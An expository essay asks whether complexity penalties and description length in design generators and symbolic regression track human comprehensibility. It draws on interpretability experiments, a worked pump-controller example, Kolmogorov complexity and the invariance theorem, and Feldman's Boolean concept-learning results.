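# Description length and complexity penalties as proxies for human comprehensibility of designs

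## Why designers penalise complexity

A design generator is a program that searches for or produces designs, such as circuits, structures, formulas or code, that meet a stated objective. Many design generators include a complexity penalty, a term in the objective that worsens a design's score as its measured complexity rises. The measure may be the number of symbols needed to write the design down, the number of parts in it, or the size of a formula. People who build these programs give several reasons for the penalty, including that simpler output is easier for a human expert to understand, which is a claim about people that needs its own evidence.

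A recent example of a generator comes from photonics, the engineering of chips that carry signals as light. Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* describes a team that specified what three chip components should do to light and set some manufacturing limits, such as how sharply the tiny structures could curve. An algorithm worked backward from these requirements, testing and refining designs until it found structures that met them. Engineers call this inverse design because the usual procedure starts from a proven design and adjusts it. The team then fabricated the components. The mirrors are about 11 micrometres long and reflect up to 98.5% of incoming light.

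*Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* describes a system from Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras that designs radio components. An evolutionary algorithm varies designs and tests them, while a neural network predicts how the candidates will behave.

### The penalised objective

Whatever the search method, the generator needs some way to rank its candidates. A common recipe adds the penalty to the error and looks for the lowest total:

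score = error + λ × complexity

The designer chooses the weight λ (lambda). When complexity is the part count, λ is how much extra error the designer will accept to remove one part. Suppose a generator has found three circuits for the same task.

| Design | Error | Parts | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.5 | **15** |
| B | 4 | 12 | 4 | **5.2** | 16 |
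| C | 3 | 40 | **3** | 7 | 43 |

Changing the penalty per part, λ, changes which circuit ranks first, even though the circuits stay the same. With no penalty, C ranks first because it is the most accurate. At λ = 0.1, C loses 4 points for its 40 parts, and B ranks first. At λ = 1, the crude five-part circuit, A, ranks first. B overtakes C at λ = 1/28 (about 0.036), and A overtakes B at λ = 6/7 (about 0.86).

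*GenSR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach with the signs reversed. GenSR is a program for symbolic regression, which searches for an explicit formula that fits data without fixing the formula's form in advance. The program maximises R² − ω × complexity, where R² measures how much of the variation in the data the formula accounts for and ω is the weight on complexity. Small values of ω gave overly complex equations, and large values gave simple ones that fitted less well.

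A designer who does not want to choose a single complexity penalty can use the Pareto front, the set of designs for which no alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another. A, B and C are on it. A fourth circuit with error 5 and 20 parts would not be, since B has both less error and fewer parts.

The table doesn't show whether an engineer could follow any of these circuits. For a designer who wants circuits that people can follow, the part count is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for comprehensibility. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it. A design generator works by optimising its objective, so this concern applies to any score in that objective.

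### Four reasons for a penalty

Designers penalise complexity partly to improve generalisation. A generator with enough adjustable parts can fit the noise in its data along with the pattern, which statisticians call overfitting. For example, a polynomial of degree nine can pass exactly through ten noisy measurements taken along a straight line, but it will usually swing far off between and beyond them. A straight line misses most of the points slightly but predicts the eleventh much better. Penalising size is a standard guard against overfitting, and designers can check that it worked by measuring the generator's error on data not used to fit it.

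Measuring error on a test set can't detect whether a formula is readable, because two formulas with the same outputs get the same error however differently they are written. Li and colleagues mention cos² x, 1 − sin² x and their Taylor expansions (long sums of powers of x), which behave alike numerically but look different. A physicist would recognise the first at a glance and might never recognise the last. In this example, the shortest form also happens to be the easiest to read.

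Designers penalise complexity partly to save money, because every part costs something and chip area is expensive. Wireless Design Online (2026) gives a range of $5,000 to $200,000 per square millimetre. A smaller chip saves that money whether or not people can understand it, and recent examples of smaller hardware include both unfamiliar and familiar designs. Live Science describes photonic components up to 500 times smaller than their predecessors, and Toby Bi, the study's first author, said that the optimiser often finds a structure "no human would have drawn". At OpenAI, AI-guided optimisation cut the area of some matrix-multiplication units on the Jalapeño chip by 10% compared with a human-optimised design, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026). Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes Brockman, OpenAI's president,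 as saying that when the company's experts reviewed the optimisations from its chip work, they found ideas already on their own lists. However, Brockman was describing his own company's product, and recognising an idea is only weak evidence of understanding a design.

Penalising complexity makes the search easier by keeping a program among short formulas, of which there are far fewer. With four operations (+, −, ×, ÷) and three symbols to combine, there are 25,920 ways to write a formula that uses three operations and about 1.18 billion ways to write one that uses six. Genetic programming, which evolves formulas by random changes and recombination, also suffers from bloat, meaning that expressions grow longer as the search goes on. *GESR* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists bloat among the method's usual weaknesses. *Complex Equation Learner* (Garmaev, Gauché and Fink, 2026) repeatedly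 removes the least useful connections from its network during training, partly to simplify the formula and partly so that training settles faster. Easier search is measured in machine time, which is separate from the time an engineer would need to work with the result.

**Easier human understanding** is the only one of these reasons that involves a reader. Test error, manufacturing cost and running time would be the same if nobody ever looked at the design. Designers would have good reason to keep the penalty weight λ above zero even if size had nothing to do with understanding, so the long success of complexity penalties in statistics and engineering is not evidence that they help readers.

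The intuition that shorter designs are easier to understand is reasonable when the designs differ greatly in size. In GenSR's benchmark comparison, one of the rival methods, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), runs to about 1.5 million tokens, which nobody is going to read, while GenSR's formulas run to about 35. But a penalty is mostly used to choose between much closer candidates, such as formulas of 22 and 27 symbols, and there the intuition gives little guidance.

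### When an expert has to approve the design

The fourth reason matters only when somebody has to check a generator's output, as is the case in much of engineering. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on the skills that chip designers will need as AI takes over more of the work, describes how reviewers trace the rationale of a colleague's design, compare the circuit with known ones, and draw on years of pattern recognition. These methods fail when a design works correctly but follows no pattern that the reviewer recognises.

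The paper identifies the objective as the cause. If the reward covers only correct function, or power, performance and area, it gives an AI agent no reason to keep to patterns that people can interpret. Since area is a measure of size, this account implies that a generator can face steady pressure towards small designs and none towards familiar ones.

A design that passes every listed test may still fail under conditions nobody thought to test, and understanding how it works can help a reviewer identify those conditions. For example, an engineer who sees that an amplifier contains a feedback path will ask whether it starts to oscillate when someone unplugs the antenna. An engineer who sees only an irregular patch of metal has no reason to add that test.

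Similar worries come up in nanophotonics and radio chip design. *The hidden dimension in nanophotonics design* (2026) describes the "Swiss-cheese" patterns that optimisers produce for light-guiding structures and leaves open whether such designs tolerate imperfections. Generators for radio chips now lay out metal as a grid of small tiles. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (2026) describes the results as hard for designers to interpret and therefore hard to debug. The layouts contain islands of metal connected to nothing and tiles that meet only at their corners, and the reader has to work out what each one does.

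Designers may understand a design that looks strange. Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton compared the layout of one AI-designed amplifier to a QR code, but he was describing only its appearance, and the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency (Toohey, 2026, *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*). *Enhanced Photonic Chip Design via Interpretable Machine Learning Techniques* (2025) describes a clearer case of designers not understanding their designs. The study used an inverse-design program called SPINS to produce four versions of a mode multiplexer, a component that takes light from two input channels and sends it down one output channel in two distinct patterns. All four came from 18 rounds of optimisation with the same design parameters. Two of them worked over a wider band of wavelengths than the others, and the paper reports that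 the team had no reliable way to tell which features were responsible.

The authors knew what the component was for and could compare its performance across versions, but they didn't know how its structure produced its behaviour. They would need to know this to improve the component deliberately or to work out why a copy had failed.

Better testing can replace some of a reviewer's work. *Academia x Industry* recommends that designers learn to write comprehensive checks for novel failures and summaries that explain unfamiliar patterns. It also sees a benefit in loose constraints, which leave an agent free to find circuits that no engineer would have conceived. *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching* (2026) proposes confidence estimates for whether a generated design will perform as specified, on the grounds that users otherwise can't tell trustworthy outputs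 from spurious ones. These estimates help a reviewer decide whether a design meets its specification, but they help much less when the reviewer suspects that the specification left something out.

### Size reported as interpretability

The assumption that less complex designs are easier to understand is probably easiest to see in symbolic regression, because the field's main appeal is that it produces formulas people can read. Papers from 2026 routinely report a formula's size as its interpretability.

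The GenSR paper counts a formula's tokens (coefficients, operators and variables) to evaluate its "interpretability and compactness". Li and colleagues add that formulas with fewer tokens are more human-readable, less prone to overfitting and closer to the underlying laws. Their sentence groups generalisation with human understanding, as though evidence for one were also evidence for the other. The other metrics in the evaluation are R² and running time.

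Garmaev and colleagues report the number of nodes in the formula's tree (each variable, constant and operation is one node) "to assess interpretability". They also use low error outside the range of the training data as a proxy for whether their program has found the true formula. They justify this second proxy by arguing that a flexible model can fit well inside the range without having the right form, but will then typically fail outside it. They give no comparable argument for using the node count to assess interpretability.

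The GESR paper counts the nodes in each expression because overly complex expressions can lose their physical meaning and become hard for humans to interpret. GESR's formulas average 22.0 nodes, against 24.8, 26.9, 28.1 and 35.8 for the four competing programs, and the paper concludes that GESR produces concise and interpretable formulas. The counts support the claim of conciseness, but the claim of interpretability assumes that a physicist understands a 22-node formula better than a 25-node one, and the paper tests only fit, size and speed.

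The machine-learning researcher Michael Pazzani objected to this habit in 2000, on the grounds that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is the only thing that affects comprehensibility. The second point matters as much as the first for design generators. Even if smaller designs are somewhat easier to follow on average, a generator that minimises size will sacrifice anything else that helps the reader, such as a familiar layout or a part with a recognisable job, whenever doing so saves a node.

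## What it means for an expert to understand a design

Pazzani objected that nobody had shown smaller models to be easier to understand. Testing whether they are requires a definition of comprehensibility that doesn't mention size. A workable definition is how well a given reader, after studying a design for a given time, can predict its behavior, explain it and find its faults. Comprehensibility then depends on the reader, the task and the time allowed, as well as the design. An amplifier that a radio engineer follows in ten minutes might take a software engineer a week. The radio engineer may also understand what the amplifier does to a signal long before she understands why it overheats.

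A part count depends only on the design, so it stays the same when the reader changes. At best it can track comprehensibility for some readers and some tasks.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) defines comprehensibility more narrowly: one model is more comprehensible than another, for a given task, if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. The paper distinguishes this from justifiability, which is how well a model fits what the reader already knows, and from plausibility, which is how likely the reader is to accept it. For example, the rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones is easy to apply, but it conflicts with what people know about weather.

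### Working out the output and explaining the parts

Much of the vocabulary in this area comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Simulatability means that a person can work out a design's output for a given input in reasonable time. In Lipton's strict version, the person steps through every calculation, using the input and the model's parameters. Decomposability means that each part of a design has a meaning the reader can grasp separately. Lipton applies this to every input, parameter and calculation.

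Lipton admits that "reasonable" time is subjective, and he points out that simulatability can refer to the size of the whole model or to the work needed to reach one answer. The two differ in a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A full tree ten questions deep has 2,047 nodes, but working out one answer takes only ten steps. A reader could simulate any single case in a minute and still not know what the whole tree does. Lipton concludes that no family of models is inherently interpretable, since a compact neural network may be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules.

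Even in a decomposable design, a reader can give a part a simple but wrong meaning. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk gives vaccination a weight that may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Someone who takes a positive weight to mean that vaccination raises the risk has misinterpreted it.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, treats every simulatable model as decomposable too. This seems wrong if simulating just means getting the right output. Anyone with a calculator can work out y = 0.37x² + 4 for a given x, but they can't explain what 0.37 stands for without knowing what x and y measure.

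Complexity penalties work best as proxies for simulatability, because each extra operation is usually another step for the reader to carry out. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) relies on this link when it limits the depth of decision trees and describes symbolic regression as pursuing simulatability through short expressions. The penalties are much more loosely linked to decomposability, because removing a symbol from a formula doesn't give the remaining symbols a meaning.

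### Seven tests of one pump controller

Researchers can test understanding in at least seven ways, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose a pump fills a water tank, and a controller repeatedly applies this rule:

- If the level is below 40%, switch the pump on.
- If the level is above 60%, switch the pump off.
- Otherwise, leave the pump as it is.

The designer has deliberately left out one safeguard. When the wire to the level sensor breaks, the sensor reads 0%. The controller then treats the tank as empty and runs the pump until the tank overflows.

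Suppose two readers study the rule for five minutes. One is an accountant who is careful with rules but knows nothing about pumps, and the other is an engineer who has run a water plant for years.

| Test | Question | Accountant | Plant engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate an output | The level is 50% and the pump is running. What does the controller do? | Leaves it running (correct) | Leaves it running (correct) |
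| Explain the parts | Why are there two thresholds? | Doesn't know | The gap prevents rapid switching |
| Recall the design | What was the rule, word for word? | Perfect | Remembers the thresholds as 35% and 65% |
| Identify the purpose | With "level" and "pump" replaced by x and y, what might the rule be for? | Doesn't know | Keeping something within a band |
| Predict the effect of a change | What happens if 40% becomes 58%? | The tank stays fuller | The tank stays fuller and the pump starts far more often |
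| Find a planted fault | What is wrong with the rule? | Nothing | It ignores sensor failure |
| Rate ease or trust | How easy is the rule, from 1 to 7? | 7 | 5 |

The accountant does well on simulation and recall and gives the higher rating, but he would approve a controller that can flood the building. The engineer catches that fault despite misremembering both numbers.

Raising the lower threshold from 40% to 58% shrinks the gap from 20 percentage points to 2. If water flows in and out at steady rates, the pump will start ten times as often, and each start heats the motor. The accountant could discover the extra starts by simulating the rule minute by minute, but he has no reason to count them because he doesn't know that they matter.

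A shorter rule is to run the pump whenever the level is below 50% and switch it off otherwise. This rule is easier to simulate because the reader doesn't need to know whether the pump was already running. But the pump would switch on and off with every ripple near the 50% mark. A design generator that scored only the water level and rule length would choose this rule.

Researchers don't always use the same test for the same term. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that measured simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. The survey tested decomposability by asking how the formula behaved when one variable moved within an interval. Answering that is closer to predicting the effect of a change than to explaining a part, so a reader could answer correctly without knowing what the variable means.

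### Simulating a model without catching its mistakes

The accountant and the engineer are invented, but experiments have found similar gaps between the tests. Most of these experiments used predictive models and lay participants instead of engineering designs and experts. They are good evidence that the tests can give different results, but weaker evidence of how much the results would differ for a chip designer.

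Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people on an online work platform. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. The groups differed in whether the model used two features or eight, and in whether participants could see its formula. The two-feature formula was:

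price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, the team randomly assigned 1,250 people to the four versions of the model or to a fifth group with no model. Those with a model guessed what it would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The group that could see the two-feature formula was clearly the best at guessing the predictions. People who saw the longer formula, with all eight features and their weights, guessed less accurately than the other groups.

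The team also included apartments that the model badly overpriced. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated figure than those who couldn't, even though someone who understood how it treats bathrooms might be expected to mark the price down sharply.

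The table gives both effects in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics and group sizes. The simulation column compares the visible two-feature formula with the other three versions. The correction column compares visible formulas with hidden ones on the three-bathroom apartment.

| Experiment | People | Advantage in simulating | Disadvantage in correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
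| 1: New York prices | 1,250 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 2: prices scaled down to US levels | 750 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| 3: own estimates before seeing the model | 1,000 | not tested | about 0 |
| 4: no warning | 397 | not tested | 0.37 |
| 4: warning about the odd room combination | 403 | not tested | about 0 |

The advantage in simulating is large, while the disadvantage in correcting is small to moderate and depends on how strange the case is. For a milder oddity, a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing the formula made no significant difference to how far people departed from the prediction. Using fewer features made the model easier to simulate but had no strong effect on how well people corrected its mistakes, so the fourth experiment used only two-feature models.

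The team suspects information overload, meaning that people who were busy with the coefficients didn't notice that the apartment was odd. The last two experiments fit this explanation. The disadvantage disappeared when people priced every apartment before they saw the model, and also when a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The team suggests having practitioners make their own predictions before they see a model's details. A design reviewer could do something similar by writing down how a circuit ought to behave before opening the generator's output, though these experiments didn't test circuit review.

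These results are not a case against transparent models, because the visible formula helped the researchers, who were experts looking for a weakness. By reading it, they saw that it placed too much value on bathrooms, and they built the strange apartments to exploit this, which they say would have been harder with a black box. The formula hindered the participants, but they were lay readers estimating prices, and they had to spot one bad prediction rather than find the flaw in the formula that produced it.

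### What ratings measure

The easiest test is to ask people how well they understand something or how much they trust it. In the first apartment experiment, people with the visible two-feature formula reported 0.25 points more confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, than people with the hidden eight-feature one. However, they followed its predictions no more closely, and the difference in confidence wasn't significant in the second experiment.

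Fürnkranz and colleagues instead asked people to judge how plausible they found rules produced by a learning program. Across five experiments, 390 people made 2,958 judgments, each time choosing the more plausible of two rules. In one pair about edible mushrooms, the longer rule listed the gill size, stalk surface, number of rings and spore print colour, while the shorter rule mentioned only the smell.

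The experiment on rule length used 1,002 of these judgments on 158 pairs. The team measured the link between length and plausibility with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 (people always prefer the shorter rule) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (they always prefer the longer one). τ was 0.37 for mushrooms, 0.20 for the quality of life in cities, 0.05 for traffic accidents and −0.01 for films. People therefore had no general preference for short rules, and they leaned towards longer ones on two of the four topics.

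Some of that preference may come from misreading the word "and". People can take "friends and colleagues" to mean everyone in either group, whereas a rule applies only to cases that meet all its conditions. When the team repeated the experiment with screening questions on this point, the preference disappeared for cities (τ = −0.03) but persisted for mushrooms (0.28). The screening also removed many more people (44% failed the initial quiz for the mushroom task, compared with 13% before), so participants in the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

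This study shows that a generator that minimises length may not produce the rules people find most convincing. It doesn't show that people understand longer rules better, because the team chose topics on which participants could follow a rule but couldn't reliably judge whether it was true, and nobody had to apply the rules to new cases. The study also gives a reason to be wary of using conviction as a measure of understanding. When participants saw how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered, their preferences followed the success rate (τ = 0.24) but showed no significant relationship with the number of films, even though a success rate based on 55 films is much less reliable than one based on 995.

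Even when people rate understandability directly, they don't always favour the shortest option. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues asked 280 people to rate explanations of credit decisions. More than 80% of the answers were positive for explanations that mentioned two features, and fewer than 75% for those that mentioned one. Explanations with three features scored slightly below those with two. The questionnaire did not test whether participants understood the explanations, so we can't tell whether two features is the best number for understanding or just for feeling comfortable.

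In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 people in the UK, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, on four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts disease risk. For each kind, participants judged one statement that the explanation could settle and one that it couldn't, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

One explanation was a chart of how a patient's predicted risk changed as two measurements varied while the other five stayed fixed. Participants correctly judged 85% of the statements that could be checked against the chart. They also had to judge whether those two measurements were the most influential of the seven. Many answered "true" or "false", even though the chart didn't contain enough information to tell.

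| Explanation | Correct on what it stated |
|---|---|
| Chart of two measurements | 85% |
| Ranking of features by importance | 68% |
| Smallest change that would alter the result | 53% |
| The full model | 50% |

On the statements that an explanation couldn't settle, participants did best with the "smallest change" format, but they were right only 39% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among three answers. They did significantly worse with the chart and the feature ranking, which they found easiest to understand. Xuan and colleagues conclude that highly comprehensible explanations are more prone to misinterpretation. Their data only partly support this, because participants also over-interpreted the full model, which was hard to read, and the difference from the two easy formats was not significant.

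The confidence results are more worrying for anyone who relies on ratings. People who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered wrongly on statements that an explanation could settle, but less confident on statements that it couldn't.

### Which tests matter to a safety reviewer

A safety reviewer wants to know whether a design contains a mistake and how the design will behave in untested conditions. Finding planted faults and predicting behaviour outside the tested range are the tasks closest to that job. An experimenter can also score both objectively, because she knows where she planted the fault and can run the design to check a prediction.

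A fault-finding test has to include sound designs and count false alarms, because a reader who rejects every design will catch every fault. People also look harder when they know something is wrong. The red warning in the apartment experiment improved participants' corrections, and telling engineers that a circuit contains a fault could inflate their scores in the same way. Planted faults also cover only the kinds of mistake the experimenter could think of.

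Simulation is useful for tracing a suspected problem, but a reader can simulate a faulty design perfectly, as the accountant did. Explaining the parts is probably more valuable because it helps identify what to check, but it is harder to mark because a fluent explanation may be false. Recall seems the weakest performance test for this purpose. A reader can memorise the pump rule without knowing what a pump is, and a reviewer normally has the design in front of her.

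Ratings are attractive partly because they are cheap. Fürnkranz and colleagues paid 7 cents per judgment, or about $207 for all 2,958. A fault-finding study needs hours from scarce engineers and someone to build convincing faults. Ratings also agree with performance in some studies. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) tested people on decision tables, trees and rules, and found that larger models lowered both accuracy and confidence.

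This is a reasonable argument for using ratings as a rough check on whether readers can follow what is written. Xuan's participants were also reasonable judges of that, but they were poor judges of what was left out. The pump rule, for example, omits a sensor check, and nobody could tell that from the accountant's rating of 7 out of 7.

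## Description length and the language it is measured in

Description length is the most general measure of a design's complexity. It is the number of symbols or bits needed to specify the design in a reference language, which is a stated set of primitives and rules. The same circuit can have a short description in one language and a very long one in another. A designer who penalises description length must therefore choose a language, and that choice affects whether a low score indicates that a reader can understand the design.

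### The shortest program that produces a design

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Here p is a program and U is a universal computer, one that can carry out any computation. The definition covers designs because engineers store layouts and wiring lists as strings of bits. A million repetitions of 01 make a string of two million bits, but a program that prints it only has to contain the pattern and the number of repetitions, and that number takes about 20 bits to write. Two million coin tosses will almost certainly have no description much shorter than a full list of the results.

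No program can compute K for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A second program could use it to go through all strings in order, stop at the first whose K is above a million bits, and print it. The second program would be only slightly longer than 10,000 bits, but by the definition of K, no program that short can print that string. Trying every short program in turn doesn't work either, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all.

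A file compressor gives an upper limit on K, because the compressed file and the decompressor together are a program that prints the original. But short strings are hard to compress in practice, as *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) points out, and the designs people hope to understand are usually short strings.

### The two-part code

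Designers who want a description length they can calculate often use a two-part code. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the basic version, which picks the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D to someone who already has H. If H predicts the data well, the description of the data only has to list the exceptions.

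Suppose the data are 1,024 yes-or-no readings from a machine. Pointing to one wrong prediction takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. (The example ignores the few bits needed to give the number of errors.)

| Rule | Bits for the rule | Errors | Bits for the errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60 | 20 | 200 | 260 |
| Medium | 150 | 3 | 30 | **180** |
| Long | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |

The medium rule has the lowest total. This is the same calculation as error + λ × complexity, except that the designer no longer picks λ directly. Each error adds as much to the total as 10 bits of rule, so λ is 0.1 errors per bit.

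However, the designer still has to choose the code that turns rules into bits. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) explains that a two-part code can be specified in many ways, and that this choice determines which models the objective favours. A code for a neural network also has to round the parameters to some precision, which affects the trade-off between the two parts (*Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, 2026). Codes for formulas need similar decisions about operators and constants. When a design has to meet its specification exactly, there are no errors to list, so the code for designs alone determines the ranking.

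### The invariance theorem and small designs

The usual reply is that the choice of language hardly matters. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) defines Kolmogorov complexity in terms of one programming language, LISP, and appeals to the invariance theorem to justify picking any universal language. The theorem says that for any two universal languages A and B there is a constant c, the same for every string, such that

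|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter for language B, written in language A. A computer that only accepts A can run a program written in B if the interpreter is placed in front of the program. The combined program is longer than the original by the length of the interpreter. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) also describes the constant as the length of an interpreter.

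The constant doesn't grow with the string. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) applies the theorem to LISP and Python and says the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. It matters a great deal for small designs, however. Suppose the interpreters are 10,000 bits long, and a generator has to choose between formulas of 22 and 27 nodes. At about 5 bits per node, the formulas take 110 and 135 bits, a difference of 25. The theorem alone would allow a change of language to shift each length by up to 10,000 bits in either direction, so it guarantees that two languages will agree on which design is simpler only if the lengths differ by more than 20,000 bits.

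*Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that the constant can also be arbitrarily large. Someone who wants a particular design to come out as the simplest can add to the language a one-symbol instruction that prints that design.

### Eight-bit parity in five languages

Many complexity penalties fall outside the invariance theorem, which covers only universal languages. A list of gates or a sum of terms is not a universal language, because it has no loops and no way to define new operations. Without the theorem, the difference between description lengths in two languages can grow without limit.

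A parity circuit with eight inputs outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Engineers use parity to detect errors in stored data. The table compares this circuit with one that outputs 1 only when all eight inputs are 1. A literal is an input or its negation.

| Reference language | Parity | All inputs are one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of products (an OR of several ANDs) | 1,024 literals | 8 literals | 128 |
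| AND, OR and NOT, nested freely | 64 literals | 8 literals | 8 |
| Two-input NAND gates | 28 gates | 14 gates | 2 |
| Two-input AND and XOR gates | 7 gates | 7 gates | 1 |
| English | 9 words | 7 words | 1.3 |

Written as a sum of products, eight-input parity needs 128 terms. Flipping any input changes the answer, so each term must include all eight inputs and therefore covers only one input pattern. Half of the 256 patterns have an odd number of ones, and each of those needs its own term.

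An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Written with AND, OR and NOT, it is (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b), which has four literals. Nesting this formula quadruples its length each time the number of inputs doubles, giving 4, 16 and 64 literals for two, four and eight inputs. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Four NAND gates make an XOR gate, and seven XOR gates combine eight inputs, so the eight-input circuit uses 28 NAND gates.

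A generator that penalises literals in a sum of products will treat eight-input parity as 128 times as complex as the eight-input all-ones circuit, while one that counts AND and XOR gates will treat the two as equally complex. With 16 inputs, parity takes 524,288 literals as a sum of products but only 15 XOR gates.

If a language allows definitions, a designer can describe XOR once using four NAND gates and then refer to it by name. If each gate or reference counts as one symbol, 8-bit parity then takes 4 + 7 = 11 symbols instead of 28. But for 2-bit parity, the definition makes the description longer, at 5 symbols instead of 4. This is a small example of the invariance theorem. A dictionary adds a fixed length, which matters most when the rest of the description is short.

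The English description is short because the reader already knows what "number" and "odd" mean. A circuit diagram with seven XOR symbols is also short for an engineer who knows XOR. A manufacturer can build each XOR from four NAND gates, so a drawing of 28 NAND gates can describe the same chip. An engineer given that drawing would have to notice the groups of four before she could recognise the function.

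### The argument that short descriptions are understandable

Even if no language is objectively correct, description length could still track comprehensibility. The argument that it does needs three claims:

- Understanding something means compressing it.
- People compress what they learn, so they find compressible things easier.
- The metric's reference language resembles the one the reader thinks in.

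If all three claims hold, a design with a short description in the metric's language also has a short description in the reader's head, and the reader will understand it more easily. The first claim is about what understanding is, so it needs a different kind of support from the other two, which psychologists can test.

Wilkenfeld defends the first claim in *Understanding as Compression*. On his account, one person understands something better than another in a given context to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and shorter description. He recalls a fellow student who memorised a long proof about a system of logic whose only connective was NAND. If the student had forgotten a single step, he would have been lost. A logician who remembers the strategy and the rules can rebuild a missing step, so she needs to memorise much less.

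This account of what separates the two is plausible, but it supports complexity penalties less than it seems to. Wilkenfeld compares two people thinking about the same thing, whereas a penalty is used to compare two designs for the same person. The description in his definition is also in the person's mind. In the pump example, both readers had the same short rule, but the plant engineer understood it better because of knowledge the rule didn't contain.

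Wilkenfeld also accepts that some compression doesn't improve understanding. A computer might store a proof efficiently by exploiting runs of similar symbols, but a person who memorised those runs would understand the proof no better. He replies that people rarely compress things this way, so the compression they do use amounts to understanding. That reply works for human minds but not for a design generator, which can exploit the patterns that people rarely use.

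He also thinks the choice of language matters relatively little, as long as the language is expressive and the data are rich. A 25-node formula is not rich data in this sense. *Compressing Graphs* takes a related view of understanding, but describes what a person understands as a compressible graph, which combines compression with the way the pieces fit together as a whole. A single number for length does not capture how the pieces fit together.

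### Do people find compressible rules easier?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from Feldman (2000), *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*. He showed people pictures of amoebas that differed in three or four yes-or-no features, such as the shape and shading of the nucleus. Some belonged to a new species and the rest didn't. Participants studied the whole set for 10 to 20 seconds and then sorted the amoebas one at a time.

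Feldman used 41 types of rule in six families, with between 20 and 57 people per family. He measured each rule's complexity as the number of literals in its shortest formula using AND, OR and NOT. People did worse on rules with more literals, and better when the smaller group of amoebas was labelled as the species. Together these two factors explained about half of the variation in performance. Within families, complexity explained between 37% and 98% of the variation, but some families had only three or four types of rule, and a straight line easily fits so few points.

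One family is especially useful here because its hardest rule is three-bit parity. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) had found that people learned type I most easily, then type II, then types III to V, which were about equally hard, and then type VI. Feldman's lengths matched this order exactly. The table adds two counts, worked out by rewriting his formulas.

| Type | Difficulty for people | Feldman's length | After further shortening | With XOR allowed |
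|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Easiest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | Second easiest | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | Middle | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | Middle | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| V | Middle | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI (parity) | Hardest | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable, so Feldman used approximate methods, which missed some shorter formulas. His formula for type III, (NOT a AND NOT (b AND c)) OR (a AND NOT b AND c), has six literals. The formula (c AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND NOT c) describes the same amoebas with four literals. After this correction, type I still has the shortest formula and parity the longest, but length no longer explains why type III is harder than type II.

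The last column is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a language-free measure. If the language includes XOR, parity needs only three literals, fewer than types III and IV, though people find parity the hardest of all. Feldman's measure predicts difficulty here only because he counted literals in a language without XOR, although he describes the measure as essentially universal.

In *The logic of human learning*, a commentary published alongside the study, Chater (2000) called the result important within the restricted domain of Boolean concepts and asked how far it might generalise. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, later extended the approach to two-dimensional categories, some regular and some highly irregular, and reported that description length accounted well for performance there too.

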